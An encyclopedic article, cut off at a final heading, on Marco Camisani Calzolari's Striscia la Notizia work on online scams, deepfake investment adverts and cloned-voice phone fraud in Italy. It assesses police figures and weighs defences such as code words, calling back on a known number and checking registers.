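# Marco Camisani Calzolari's Striscia la Notizia segments on AI, deepfakes and online scams

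## The presenter, the programme and the segments

Marco Camisani Calzolari, born in Milan in 1969, is a university lecturer and broadcaster. For about ten years he explained digital technology on Striscia la Notizia, a satirical news programme that also featured comedians, dancers and a large red puppet. It aired on Canale 5, a channel of the Italian commercial broadcaster Mediaset. His segments covered subjects from everyday computing to online fraud and, later, AI.

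Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned from existing examples. Chatbots and image generators are familiar kinds. A deepfake is a video, image or recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Definitions for the general public are often narrower. RSI's *Cosa sono i deepfake*, an explainer from the Swiss public broadcaster, covers only video, usually of faces. Polizia di Stato's *Postale*, an Italian police notice about fake investment adverts, also includes manipulated images. Neither definition covers a telephone call made with voice cloning, which is the use of AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of it.

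### A news parody that chased swindlers

Antonio Ricci created Striscia in 1988. According to iiab.live's encyclopedia entry *Striscia la notizia*, the programme had two comedians as hosts and parodied the daily news, which aired just before it. Its local reporters, also comedians, went after government corruption and scams.

Mixing investigation with entertainment was central to Striscia la Notizia. Il Giornale's elegy for the programme, *“Striscia”: la fine di un’epoca tv* (2026), describes how an inquiry into people faking disabilities could sit beside a dancer, a report on restaurants that cheat their customers and a joke mocking the prime minister. The programme's puppet, the Gabibbo, was two metres tall and shouted. Public figures who had embarrassed themselves received a golden tapir, and refusing it looked worse than taking it. The programme's targets included a "belly-melting" product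 sold by Wanna Marchi, a television saleswoman whom a court later convicted of fraud.

Il Giornale attributes the programme's authority to Ricci's insight that Italians have little faith in institutions and boundless faith in the neighbour who unmasks a cheat. It adds that for at least two generations nobody really distinguished a news item from a "Striscia" news item. This is a columnist's rhetoric, not audience research, but it suggests why a warning about fraud might have more effect on Striscia than in an official leaflet. It also suggests where the danger lay, because viewers saw the warnings and the jokes on the same programme. In September 2019, Blitz Quotidiano reported, one of those jokes was a deepfake of the former prime minister Matteo Renzi.

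The State Police (Polizia di Stato) drew on that authority long before AI became a common worry. In a joint project with the programme's editorial staff, the police undertook to publish a weekly description of a common swindle on their website, with a Striscia video showing how easily the swindlers worked. The project was aimed at potential victims, "often elderly", and above all at their relatives and acquaintances.

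One entry, published by Polizia di Stato (2012), describes a two-person doorstep scam. The first scammer gets an elderly woman to show where she keeps her savings while the second empties her purse. Then the first distracts her with a receipt to sign while the second takes the savings and valuables from the other rooms. The police drew a general rule from the case, advising people to be wary of anyone who enters the house on any pretext, even the most believable, because these scammers are good at being believable.

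### How a report ran

Striscia segments were short, though bigger investigations ran longer. Of three reports on Mediaset Infinity, the broadcaster's streaming service, one from 2018 on poaching near Brescia lasts two minutes, and one from 2015 about a trainee who practised as a lawyer without having passed the state exam lasts three. The third, from November 2024, lasts eight minutes. In it, a statistics professor examined the run of valuable boxes that stayed in play until the end of *Affari Tuoi*, a television game show, and estimated that such a sequence would occur once in 100,000 years. The head of a consumers' association also commented. None of these reports was Camisani Calzolari's work, but they show that a Striscia correspondent could expect a few minutes to present a concrete case, sometimes with an expert.

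Striscia usually covered fraud by pursuing the alleged fraudster. L'Unione Sarda's *Sinnai ends up on Striscia La Notizia* describes the correspondent Moreno Morello flying to Sardinia to track down a young man who, according to his victims, persuaded online sellers to send him goods and never paid. To reassure them, he sent identity documents, a photograph of a fake Italian Red Cross badge and a video of himself in a fake army uniform. Sellers were already accepting pictures and videos as proof of identity, and a costume was enough to fool them. Deepfakes made that kind of proof easier to forge and made it possible to forge somebody else's face.

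Cassandra Crossing's *Truffati od indotti in errore* (2019) discusses a fraud that Striscia had covered in two episodes, in which a supposed buyer telephoned people who had just advertised something fairly expensive online. The column credits the programme with exposing the scheme and warning the public, but calls its educational work very poor because the coverage needed a better explanation and a more general frame. The criticism is of the programme and does not single out Camisani Calzolari. Still, any television warning can fairly be judged by whether viewers can apply it to the next scam, and that is harder to achieve with AI. Showing a doorstep trick once is useful because the trick can stay the same for decades, whereas the visible flaws of a deepfake may disappear with the next version of the software. Viewers who have learned only to spot those flaws would then be worse off than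 those who have learned to check another way.

### The digital correspondent

Camisani Calzolari's job was closer to teaching than to pursuing wrongdoers. L'Unione Sarda's *Marco Camisani Calzolari in Sardinia against online scams* describes a weekly column that explained computing to a general audience. Tgcom24's *Attacchi hacker e IA, Camisani Calzolari* (2026), an interview on Mediaset's own news site, calls him the programme's correspondent and scientific consultant on digital matters "for ten years", which would put his start in about 2016. The ten years are probably a round number, because his earlier slot as digital expert on *Uno Mattina*, a morning programme on the public channel Rai 1, ran until 2017.

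Camisani Calzolari had already worked on fakes in 2012, when his algorithm for separating real Twitter followers from automated accounts drew international press coverage. It looked for signs of human activity such as a name, a picture, an address and the use of punctuation, and it treated an account as genuine if it had at least 50 posts and more than 30 followers. This test rejects real people who read but seldom post, and it can accept bots that post often. Judging a video by outward signs of authenticity has the same weakness, since it can reject real footage and accept fakes.

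During his years on Striscia, he also took on public roles. In 2023 he joined the committee on AI at the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the prime minister's office. From August 2024 he served as an expert for the national cybersecurity agency, and he appeared in its campaign on NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. These appointments gave him official standing, but he was also advising the government while presenting on a programme famous for mocking it.

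Polizia di Stato (2024) announced a campaign with the rental company Airbnb against holiday scams and named Camisani Calzolari as its *testimonial*, the Italian word for the public face of a campaign. It said that he already collaborated with the police on online fraud. The force made him an honorary police officer the same year. Some biographies go further and call him the official spokesperson of the State Police, but being the face of a campaign did not make him a spokesperson for the force, and what he said on Striscia was not automatically police advice.

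### What he warned of before generative AI was widespread

The best dated record of his earlier warnings comes from the police and not from television. On 26 November 2022 Polizia di Stato's *Postale* (2022) announced "Cyber Hygiene", a series of video clips that he had made with the Polizia Postale, the branch of the State Police that deals with crime online. The clips were for the State Police's social media channels. Their subjects were:

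- revenge porn, the publication of intimate images without consent;
- phishing, a fraudulent message that poses as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, data or money;
- fake text messages from a bank;
- fake financial advisers;
- online shopping fraud;
- scams built around a parcel, a Christmas tree, a luxury house, an insurance policy, a false official record search and a supposed fine for visiting porn sites.

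OpenAI released ChatGPT four days later. Nothing on the list needs AI, and it includes no deepfakes or cloned voices, but hardly any of it is out of date. A fake financial adviser can now appear with a celebrity's face, and a fake bank message can be free of the spelling mistakes that used to give it away. Swindlers still want the same things from their victims, which is a reason to judge later advice more by whether it protects money and passwords than by whether it teaches people to recognise AI.

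The earlier joint project with Striscia had focused mostly on elderly victims. In the Airbnb campaign, however, Polizia di Stato reported that members of Generation Z and millennials fell for online fraud more often than older people did, and that such offences had risen by 6% between 2022 and 2023. Camisani Calzolari also called the young the most exposed in an October 2026 interview with Tgcom24, and said that knowing how to use social media does not mean knowing its risks. Both accounts can be right, because door-to-door swindlers look for people who are at home, while online swindlers find people who shop and book online.

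It is much less certain how common the problem is. L'Unione Sarda reported that the audience at a seminar he gave in Selargius, Sardinia, heard that about 12.7 million people in Italy had been victims of online scams in 2024. That would be more than a fifth of the population. According to the same report, the Polizia Postale handled 18,714 cases, an increase of 15%. That is nearly 680 estimated victims for every police case. Many people never report a small loss, but a gap that wide suggests that the two figures measure different things, and the larger one would need a definition of "victim" before readers could rely on it much.

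By the time of the Tgcom24 interview, he was describing cybercrime as an industry, with organised groups, services for hire and ransoms treated as revenue. He explained it through its effects on daily life. An attack on a health authority postpones tests, one on a supermarket shuts down tills and leaves shelves empty, and one on a town council delays certificates and payments. He said attackers choose victims who cannot stop operating and will therefore pay. He also recommended code words, even within the family.

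### Off the schedule

Striscia la Notizia lost its regular evening slot in the 2025–26 season and came back for only five specials, il Giornale reported. Its website was still active on 2 July 2026, when the programme posted *Studenti da tutto il mondo in visita a Striscia* (2026), which celebrated a student visit to its museum and 38 years of satirical news.

Mediaset presented its 2026–27 schedules a week later, on 9 July, a date given by the news aggregator Zazoom in *Mediaset potrebbe chiudere Striscia la Notizia dopo 38 anni* (2026). ComingSoon.it's *Striscia La Notizia, Pier Silvio Berlusconi svela cosa accadrà al programma* reports that the chief executive, Pier Silvio Berlusconi, addressed the programme's future at the event. On 20 July, Zazoom's short summary *Striscia la Notizia verso la chiusura* (2026) called the decision to close seemingly final but noted that the channel's managers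 had issued no official statement.

Reports of the programme's end became more definite in late July. On 28 July Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Striscia la Notizia verso la cancellazione* (2026) reported that the social media accounts had stopped, that all the staff had been sent on leave and that Mediaset's channels would no longer have room for the programme. A day later Il Giornale gave a milder account, in which the site and accounts would be inactive for the summer, mainly to save money, and some people feared that this was the end. *Addio definitivo a Striscia la Notizia dopo 38 anni* (Criscuolo, 2026) announced a definitive farewell in its headline, but its summary described the programme as heading towards cancellation. *Striscia, la notiziona stavolta è lei stessa* (Varani, 2026) was a mock death notice for a show that "might" not return. It attributed the rumours to the show's absence from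 the schedules, the transfer of its social media accounts to the company and the halt to Ricci's production unit.

On 18 August, Desideri (2026) stated as fact, no longer in the conditional, that the programme was closing after 38 years. The article, *Striscia La Notizia, quel che resta di un'epoca televisiva*, also asked where its familiar faces would appear next. The programme's absence from the schedules is well established. Journalists inferred permanent closure from that absence and from the silent accounts. They are probably right, but a paused programme would have looked much the same in August.

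## Fake celebrities and deepfake advertisements

Camisani Calzolari reported a scam that used the name of Tommaso Mazzanti, an Italian entrepreneur. Someone opened a fake account as Mazzanti, wrote to users privately and tried to convince them that they were owed a nonexistent prize. The case appears in the AI Incident Database's *False Crosetto, scams like this can hit anyone* (2025), a translated article from la Repubblica. The newspaper describes Camisani Calzolari as Striscia's technologist but does not link the case to an episode, so he may have reported it outside the programme. The article mentions no victim who paid.

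AI does not seem to have played any part in the case either. La Repubblica cited it, along with fake Facebook profiles of American actress Sandra Bullock's sister, as an example of fraud that does not need AI. Scammers used those profiles to take large sums from victims, and the profiles kept multiplying after complaints to Meta, Facebook's owner, and legal action. A fake profile needs little more than a name and some copied photographs. Scammers persuade victims mostly through private conversation, because nobody else is there to object and the victim seems to have a famous person's attention.

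The Polizia Postale investigated a similar case involving the singer Mr. Rain after a report from the public. According to Polizia di Stato's *Attenzione alle truffe romantiche online*, a fake account in his name tried to win users' affection and trust before asking them for money.

AI makes this old scheme easier to run. *La minaccia dei deepfake*, a June 2026 leaflet from the Swiss police's crime-prevention service, Prevenzione Svizzera della Criminalità, gives the invented example of a couple called Anita and Rolf. Rolf says he is an engineer on an Atlantic oil platform. They chat every day until he says he is ill and his accounts are blocked, and asks her for help. The man posing as Rolf speaks another language, so he uses AI to translate his messages and to adapt a photograph from the internet to each new situation. Anita would learn more by asking why a man she has never met needs her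 money than by studying the pictures.

### How a fake advert is made

Camisani Calzolari's segments on deepfake adverts are hard to trace, so it is unclear whom they showed or what he told Striscia's viewers to look for. His 2022 clip on false financial advisers was part of the police campaign on social media. But police, regulators and journalists have described the adverts themselves in some detail.

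One of two common ways to make a celebrity appear to say something they never said is to put their face on an imitator in a video. Software trained on pictures of both people separates what changes from moment to moment (expression, head angle, lighting) from what makes each face recognisable. For each frame, it draws the celebrity's face with the imitator's expression and blends the edges into the imitator's hair and neck. Blitz Quotidiano's *Il falso Allegri su Striscia la Notizia* describes one such fake, a satirical interview in which the face of the football coach Massimiliano Allegri covered an imitator's.

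Lip matching changes only the mouth and the area around it. Software trained on footage of people talking learns which mouth shapes go with which sounds, then redraws that part of a real video, frame by frame, to fit a new soundtrack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a group of scam videos in 2024 and concluded that most had probably begun as legitimate footage. The attackers added AI-generated speech and altered the lips to match. They usually impersonated Elon Musk, but also Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the president of Singapore, and the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson.

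With lip matching, most of what the viewer sees is genuine because the clothes, gestures and studio come from a real recording, so viewers can correctly recognise the set. A familiar set can also help a scam when the whole scene is fake. In 2026 a video placed Safiria Leccese, a Mediaset presenter, in what looked like the studio of her programme *Super partes*. The AI Incident Database lists Italian press reports in which she complained that swindlers had used her image to ask for money and that many people had fallen for it.

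These deepfakes are cheap to make. Umberto Torelli's *Gemelli digitali* (2025) gives prices of about €100 for thirty seconds of lip matching and €150 for replacing the whole face.

### Venier, the Bank of Italy and ENI

The television presenter Mara Venier was an early Italian target. On 5 October 2023 the news agency ANSA and several newspapers reported that a fake video of her with Elon Musk was promoting an investment. She took legal action, and QuotidianoNet quoted her as asking for damages and complaining that there was no serious law. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake of Mara Venier Used in Financial Scam*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, collects the headlines. The entry's AI-generated summary also states that the video caused financial harm, but the headlines do not identify anyone who lost money.

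The OECD's *Mara Venier Victim of AI Deepfake Scam Promoting Financial Fraud* (2024) lists reports of another case seven months later, this time a false interview involving Venier and the journalist Alessandro Sallusti, and of a new complaint to the authorities. Blitz Quotidiano's *Striscia la Notizia e il fuori onda misterioso di Mara Venier* records that Striscia had broadcast a deepfake with Venier's face, made as a joke, in May 2020.

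The fakes also exploited people's trust in the institutions they might consult about an investment. In August 2024 the Bank of Italy warned of videos that imitated the faces and voices of financial regulators, including its own officials, as well as other senior officials and well-known people. According to VareseNews' *Banca d’Italia* (2024), the bank advised people to distrust the message, ignore any request in it and avoid sharing it.

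The Bank also stated that it had authorised none of these videos, so a viewer who sees one of its officials recommending an investment can dismiss the video because of what it proposes, however realistic it looks. Without that statement, the advice would seem circular, since a viewer would have to know that a video is fake before treating it as fake.

The largest of these Italian cases concerned the energy company ENI. On 23 February 2024, the Polizia di Stato announced that the Polizia Postale in Lazio had blocked 473 websites, accounts and adverts for false investments. The scammers had used ENI's trademark and its chief executive's image, often in deepfake videos. ENI's security staff helped with the investigation, which also identified some of the people who turned the proceeds into usable money. Only some of the 473 involved deepfakes, and the announcement does not give their number.

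### From the advert to the blocked withdrawal

The scam starts by asking the victim for a sum small enough to seem worth a try. Creatori di Futuro's *I “Signori della truffa” a cui Mark Zuckerberg non vuole rinunciare* describes an advert in which a deepfake of the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, asked for €240 and spoke of earnings of up to €45,000 without the risk of losing everything.

Clicking the advert opens a fake news page. *We exposed a global AI scam*, an investigation by the British consumer organisation Which?, explains how the scammers rent server space, publish an invented article about the investment and add a form for the reader's contact details. They then place adverts on Facebook and Instagram that link to the page. The article makes the offer look like something a newspaper has reported, and the form gives the scammers the contact details of people who are already interested.

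The Polizia di Stato's *Polizia Postale* warns of pages offering shares in companies partly owned by the Italian state, where swindlers use a form to collect personal and tax details so they can get into victims' bank accounts.

The "adviser" then telephones the victim. Which? found that the caller can choose the number that appears on the victim's screen, so victims cannot rely on a local number. The celebrity hardly matters now, because the victim is dealing with a person who answers questions, and any doubts about the video may fade during the conversation. The adviser explains how to pay money into a supposed trading account, but the transfer goes to a bank account that the swindlers control.

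The victim then sees the investment appear to grow. According to Polizia di Stato, apparently fast returns persuade people to put in more money. The swindlers invent these gains, but seeing them eases the victim's most natural worry, that the first deposit might have been a mistake.

When victims try to withdraw the money, the swindlers demand "unblocking costs". People who believe they have a large balance will see the fee as a small price for recovering it. The police say that paying it never gets the money back. They advise reporting the fraud quickly, because they can ask foreign forces to urgently block the sums paid, which usually go abroad.

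Little of this sequence depends on AI. The deepfake attracts victims, and the scammers then use the false page, the call and the invented balance to take their money. A warning about the video alone leaves out several later points at which a victim could still stop.

### How much money is involved

According to Cottone's *Online trading scams*, Italy's Polizia Postale handled 18,714 online scam cases in 2024, including 4,909 false trading cases in which victims lost €147 million. The police investigated 388 people. L'Indipendente's *L'intelligenza artificiale è sempre più protagonista delle truffe sulle fatture* cites police figures for losses from all online scams, which rose about 32%, from €137 million in 2023 to €181 million in 2024.

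False trading made up about a quarter of the cases and four fifths of the money lost. The average loss was about €30,000 per case for false trading and about €2,500 for everything else. At Torelli's prices, the average false trading loss would pay for some 300 half-minute lip-synced videos, so swindlers can afford to make many adverts that fool nobody.

The police figures cover false trading of every kind, not just deepfakes, and include frauds that began with a plain text advert or a telephone call. L'Indipendente notes that most online scams still rely on familiar techniques such as phishing and pyramid schemes. The police figures do show that false trading deserves most of a television presenter's time if the aim is to protect people's savings.

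### Looking for flaws or checking the offer

A common tip is to look for visible faults, such as lips that lag behind the words, a blurred edge around the face or teeth that change shape. A clear fault is a good reason to distrust a video, but a viewer who has learned to look for faults may take their absence as a sign that the video is real.

Prevenzione Svizzera della Criminalità warns that manipulated material can look very realistic even to specialists. It cites no experiment, so this is a professional judgement. There is some indirect support from accounting, where L'Indipendente reports that experienced auditors struggle to tell AI-generated receipts from real ones. It also reports that these fakes made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents found by AppZen, an expense-checking company, in September 2025, up from almost none. Moving faces may give more away than receipts, but auditors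 are paid to look closely, while most people see an advert briefly on a phone, where a small, compressed picture hides the blurs they are supposed to notice.

Someone who is good at spotting fakes can still be fooled if they see many adverts. The swindler needs to succeed only once, and can keep trying at €100 a time. Suppose, hypothetically, that a viewer has an 80% chance of recognising each fake, independently of the others. The chance of recognising all of the next ten is then about 11%, and it rises to about 60% if the viewer recognises 95% of fakes. A viewer who is fooled by a video may still not send money.

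Detection software does not solve the problem. Torelli mentions DeepFake-o-Meter, an open-source service from the University at Buffalo that scans videos for signs of manipulation. But people have to be suspicious before they would use it, and a wrong "all clear" could do more harm than no test. The Swiss police recommend caution with any tool presented as infallible.

Their own advice is to think about who published the material and why, to check whether several reliable outlets report the same thing, and to tell the platform about a fake without sharing it. The leaflet's investment example shows how this can go wrong. Paul, who is about to retire on a small pension, sees a reference to an article in the Swiss newspaper *Blick* in which the tennis player Roger Federer reveals how he increased his wealth. He reads the interview and finds a link to a platform where he can start investing with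 250 francs. In a sense he has checked the source, but the criminals copied the *Blick* page, invented the interview and faked Federer's picture and video.

In a fact sheet on crypto fraud, ESMA (2026), the EU's securities markets authority, tells readers to find a company's contact details independently and never to rely on those supplied by the suspected swindler, who may pretend to be authorised or imitate the website of an authorised firm. Readers can then look the firm up in ESMA's register and check the warnings issued by their national securities regulator, which in Italy is Consob.

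In the ENI case, the Italian police also advised people to consult Consob and to distrust promises of immediate and very high gains. They went further and told people not to trust investment adverts that use famous faces or the logos of companies and institutions. For a mass audience, this last rule is better than any list of visual faults because it applies equally to a crude fake, a perfect fake and a real celebrity paid to promote a bad investment. It would occasionally put somebody off a legitimate product, but that is a minor drawback.

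The police list also includes a valid VAT number and an existing registered office, but this is a weaker check because a scammer can set up a company or copy the details of a real one.

Swindlers also adapt to sceptical questions. The Swiss police point out that a reader might ask why Federer would discuss his investments in public, and that criminals have prepared for this by circulating false stories about celebrities who were beaten up for revealing their financial secrets. Checking Consob's register is safer than judging whether an offer is plausible, because a good enough story can explain away almost any doubt but cannot put a firm on the register, provided that people check before they talk to the adviser.

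### The platforms that sell the space

All of this advice leaves viewers to protect themselves, but Creatori di Futuro puts much of the blame on Meta, which sells the swindlers advertising space. It draws on a Reuters investigation into the company's income from scam adverts.

Mediaset, Striscia's broadcaster, has made the same complaint. In Il Sole 24 Ore, Mediaset's representative, Longhini, rejects the platforms' assurance that they are doing everything reasonable and argues that court proceedings have shown otherwise. He says they already have technology that could "decisively limit" the problem. Mediaset has filed civil lawsuits and criminal complaints, and has turned to Consob and to AGCM, the competition authority. It has good reason to object when swindlers use its presenters' faces, but it also competes with Meta for advertising money, so its claims about what the platforms could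 do need support from a source with less at stake.

The company's lawsuits are not evidence of what its correspondent said on air, and no traceable segment shows Camisani Calzolari making the same charge against the platforms. If his segments dealt only with what viewers should do, they left out the platforms, which can remove an advert for everyone at once. The police removed the 473 ENI sites, accounts and adverts, but only after swindlers had put them online.

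## Cloned voices and telephone scams

A fraudulent phone call, unlike an advert, is usually over before anyone else knows about it. The person who answers has to judge it alone, quickly, and sometimes while afraid for a relative. Advice is therefore most useful if people have heard it before they get such a call.

No traceable segment shows Camisani Calzolari demonstrating or explaining a cloned voice on Striscia. His documented advice is that relatives or colleagues agree on a code word in advance so that they can confirm who is calling. He gave it to Tgcom24 in October 2026, after the programme had gone off the air.

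The closest example from Striscia itself is older and involves no AI. One entry in the programme's joint series with the police, illustrated by a Striscia video, describes a stranger who tells an elderly man that he is a former classmate of the man's son. The father asks, "Whose, Marco's?", which gives the stranger the son's name. The stranger then says that Marco has bought a leather jacket from him and asks the father to pay for it. Polizia di Stato advised people in this position to ring the relative themselves from their own mobile phone, which works just as well when the stranger can imitate the relative's voice.

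### How a short recording becomes new speech

A few seconds of recording are enough to clone a voice, according to the 2025 la Repubblica article in the AI Incident Database. The software needs so little because its developers have already trained it to produce speech, using many hours of recordings of different people. From these it has learned how written words correspond to sounds and how speakers differ in pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm, so the new recording is needed only to determine which voice to produce.

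The software reduces the recording to a set of numbers that describe the voice. The scammer types a sentence, and the software uses the text and those numbers to predict how strong each sound frequency should be from one moment to the next, then turns that prediction into audio. Another method, voice conversion, starts with the scammer's own speech and changes the voice while keeping the words, the timing and much of the emotion. This suits a live conversation because the scammer can answer questions and sob when needed.

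A telephone line also helps the scammer because it often carries a narrower range of frequencies than a good recording. This hides some of a clone's faults, and a listener can blame the rest on a bad connection. Crying distorts a voice too. In Treviso in 2025, la Repubblica reported, an 84-year-old woman heard what seemed to be her daughter in tears, saying she had been in a car accident and needed money. The mother handed €30,000 to a scammer. In 2023, scammers cloned a 15-year-old girl's voice to stage a kidnapping and demanded a ransom from her mother, who discovered the deception in time.

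Marco Ramilli, founder of the start-up IdentifAI, argued in il Giornale's *Ha fatto bene* (2026) that copying a voice is now easy and called for stronger controls. He also pointed out that cloning a voice without consent is a crime. That may deter pranksters, but someone already committing fraud has little reason to worry about a second offence.

### The number on the screen

People who doubt a voice can't rely on the caller's number to confirm it, because swindlers can falsify the number, as the false investment advisers do. ACSI (2021), the consumers' association of Italian-speaking Switzerland, warned that the telephone system offers no guarantee against this practice, called spoofing. Polizia di Stato's *La Polizia postale informa* explains that swindlers use internet telephony to hide behind real numbers. Some use the numbers that a bank or the post office normally uses to contact customers,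 and others have copied the numbers of police offices.

The victim's phone can even show the name of somebody they know, because it matches the incoming number with its address book. A mother who sees her daughter's name and hears her daughter's voice seems to have two separate confirmations, but the caller has faked both. If she hangs up and dials her daughter's number, she reaches her real daughter, because spoofing changes only what the receiving phone displays.

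Scammers using a false number can do great damage without cloning a voice. Polizia di Stato describes a man of about eighty in Milan who lost €241,000, eight times the loss in Treviso. A text message that appeared to come from his bank warned him of a cyberattack on his phone and accounts and invited him to click on a link to protect his money. The fraud also involved telephone calls. A cloned voice would have added little, because few customers know the voices of their bank's fraud staff.

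Intesa Sanpaolo's *La truffa dei fondi da salvare* describes a version of this routine that begins with a text message leading to a copy of the bank's website, which collects the victim's credentials. The scammer then telephones, posing as an anti-fraud operator from the bank or the Polizia Postale, and talks about fraudulent transactions that are "temporarily blocked". The bank advises customers to hang up and contact it directly, or to ask someone they trust for help.

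La Repubblica reported in 2025 that no app could infallibly recognise a cloned voice during a call. Apps such as Truecaller can flag a suspicious number, but only if the scammer has already used it for similar calls, so they are little help when the scammer fakes a relative's number. The newspaper saw more promise in filters that would let telephone companies block calls with falsified numbers. The communications regulator, Agcom, had been requesting such filters for some time.

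### The false Crosetto calls

In early 2025 swindlers used false phone numbers and cloned voices against some of Italy's best-known business leaders. According to nss magazine's *A “fake minister” tried in vain to scam Giorgio Armani* (2025), the callers posed as associates of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked for large sums to ransom journalists supposedly held hostage in the Middle East. Their targets included Armani, Patrizio Bertelli and Diego Della Valle.

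The first calls could seem harmless. Crosetto wrote on X on 6 February that he had learned of the scheme when a friend, a prominent businessman, phoned to find out why the minister's office had called asking for his mobile number. Nobody had yet asked the friend for money, so a warning about urgent payments would not have applied, but he exposed the fraud by contacting Crosetto directly.

The callers' numbers had a Rome prefix, and some belonged to the minister's staff, so anyone who looked up those numbers would have wrongly concluded that the calls were genuine. People could have verified the calls by phoning the ministry.

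The callers also used AI to imitate the voices of Crosetto and his entourage. A code word would not have helped most of their targets, who had probably never agreed one with him. A private question works only between people who know each other. One worked at Ferrari in July 2024, when a manager became suspicious of a caller with the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asked a question about Vigna's private life that the impostor could not answer.

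The story was well timed, because Cecilia Sala, an Italian journalist whom Iran had detained, had been in the news only weeks before. A hostage crisis also gave the callers an excuse for haste and secrecy, which discourage people from checking. A supposed assistant to the minister told the executive office of Menarini, a pharmaceutical company, about "national security matters" and promised that "the Republic will be grateful".

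The callers wanted transfers to foreign accounts, reportedly in Hong Kong, and promised that the Bank of Italy would reimburse the money. A government seems unlikely to ask a fashion designer to pay a ransom this way. Even if targets believed the voice, the request alone gave them good reason to refuse, or at least to telephone the Bank of Italy before paying.

Massimo Moratti, former president of the football club Inter Milan, was the first to say publicly that the callers had deceived him. He told Il Sole 24 Ore that everything had seemed real and that it could have happened to anyone.

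In nss magazine's account, the targets who escaped did so because they had access to Crosetto or asked for paperwork, not because they heard a fault in the voice. The Aleotti family, who run Menarini, could easily reach Crosetto, and their staff became suspicious. Pietro Gussalli Beretta, of the arms-making family, knew Crosetto personally. Armani's office asked for a formal written request from his ministry, but none arrived.

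La Repubblica warned that anyone who handles a company's bank transfers could face a smaller version of the same fraud. Like most people, such an employee probably doesn't have a minister's private number, and so could copy only Armani's method. But a swindler could forge a letter, so it would be safer to ring the ministry on a number from its official website.

### Code words and calling back

The code word that Camisani Calzolari recommended is for a different case, in which the caller claims to be someone close to the victim. *Frodi e truffe finanziarie online nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Consob's Italian version of a 2025 fact sheet by the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities, also advises families to agree on a secret phrase and ask for it when a caller with a familiar voice urgently requests money.

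A code word works however good the clone is, because the software copies a person's voice but not what the person knows. It is also better than a question about a pet or a school, since the answer may be on social media. The European authorities warn that posts, photographs and group chats are valuable sources for scammers, so it is safer for a family to agree on the word in person than in its group chat.

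A frightened parent may forget to ask for the agreed word, and a daughter who really has had an accident may not remember it. A scammer can also say that there is no time for games. Families therefore need to decide beforehand what to do if the caller cannot give the word. The sensible response is to hang up and ring the relative on a number they already have.

Calling back on a known number is useful in more situations than a code word. A guide on the Italian bank BPP's website describes two typical calls that use AI: a caller using a relative's voice asks for an urgent transfer, or a fake bank operator asks for credentials and one-time codes. A code word protects against only the first, while calling back exposes both and would have exposed the fake Crosetto too. A code word is a useful second check if the relative doesn't answer, but a television presenter with time for only one piece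 of advice should recommend calling back.

The European authorities recommend both. They also tell people never to share a PIN, a password or their screen, and never to install remote-access software for a caller. They advise victims to stop any transfers, contact their bank through official channels, change all their passwords and report the fraud. Victims should also expect a second attempt, in which somebody posing as a public authority offers to recover the lost money for a fee.

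Some of the warning signs in the fact sheet are less useful. One is an unexpected call from an unknown number, but the authorities explain elsewhere in the sheet that swindlers can falsify a bank's number. Others are unnatural intonation, missing pauses and speech that is too smooth or robotic. The authorities concede that AI voices can sound very natural, and they cite no listening test showing that people can use these signs to tell a clone from a real voice. A voice without these signs may still be cloned, just as a video without visible faults may still be fake.

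They also don't cite a trial showing that people who receive such warnings lose less money. The argument for code words and calling back is based on how the scam works, and both help only people who remember to use them under pressure.

### Are the young most exposed?

The headline of the Tgcom24 interview includes the claim that everyone is a target. Camisani Calzolari's examples of the cybercrime "industry" were mostly attacks on organisations, and he described the ideal victim as anyone with "valuable data and weak defences", which in his view fits many Italian public bodies. He also argued that an institution's cybersecurity is "our security". Telephone fraud partly supports that argument, because records stolen from a hospital or a town council could give scammers the personal details that make a call convincing. The European authorities also warn that a caller who knows such details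 is not necessarily trustworthy.

He also claimed that young people are the most exposed, though he thought it useless to preach to them. The best support for this claim comes from the 2024 police campaign with Airbnb that he fronted. Polizia di Stato's *Campagna antitruffa per una vacanza sicura* (2024) cites figures from Consumerismo, a consumer association, showing that one in five Italians reported at least one scam while shopping online. Among those aged 25 to 34, the share was 33.1%.

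Airbnb's surveys in other countries suggest why. In the Netherlands, 31% of people aged 18 to 24 and 33% of those aged 25 to 34 were willing to pay for a holiday by bank transfer, a less secure method, compared with 14% of people over 65. In Spain, half of Generation Z used a different password for every account, compared with 60% of baby boomers. One of the campaign's messages is that young people take risks when they make arrangements outside trusted booking platforms. Airbnb has a commercial interest in that message, but this does not explain the difference in passwords.

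These figures cover shopping, holidays and online habits, not how often people fall for telephone scams. For calls, the police evidence suggests the opposite. Polizia di Stato warns that a growing number of older people are being deceived by false lawyers, or by callers who imitate a relative's voice and ask for money or jewellery to settle a dispute after a road accident. The Treviso case was almost exactly like this.

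Polizia di Stato also counted 25,825 scams against older people in 2022. That total includes more than telephone fraud, and without a matching figure for younger people it cannot show which group is at greater risk. Camisani Calzolari's claim is well supported for online shopping, but applying it to cloned voices would be a mistake. A sensible campaign would encourage young people to set up a code word with their grandparents.

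### What the figures count

*Truffe vocali con AI* (Innocenti, 2026), an article on the news site Notizie.it, reports the Polizia Postale's figure of more than €269 million in Italian losses from all computer fraud in the most recent year. The article's summary attributes the whole amount to AI voice fraud. Cloned voices can account for only part of these losses, and the article gives no separate figure for them.

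Counting these cases separately would be difficult because few victims record the call, and scammers were imitating relatives long before they had software to do it. A parent who hears a few sobbed words over a poor line may be unable to tell the police whether the voice was computer-generated or an actor's, and an investigator without a recording would also struggle to tell.

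## Satirical deepfakes on the same programme

While Camisani Calzolari was its digital correspondent, Striscia la Notizia also made and broadcast its own deepfakes as comedy. By May 2020 the programme was showing them "as usual", according to Blitz Quotidiano.

Press reports on these videos do not mention Camisani Calzolari, and there is no record of him commenting on them. He holds the title of scientific consultant, but that is not evidence that anyone consulted him about the videos. On the available evidence, they were the programme's work rather than his.

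### Renzi, Allegri and Venier

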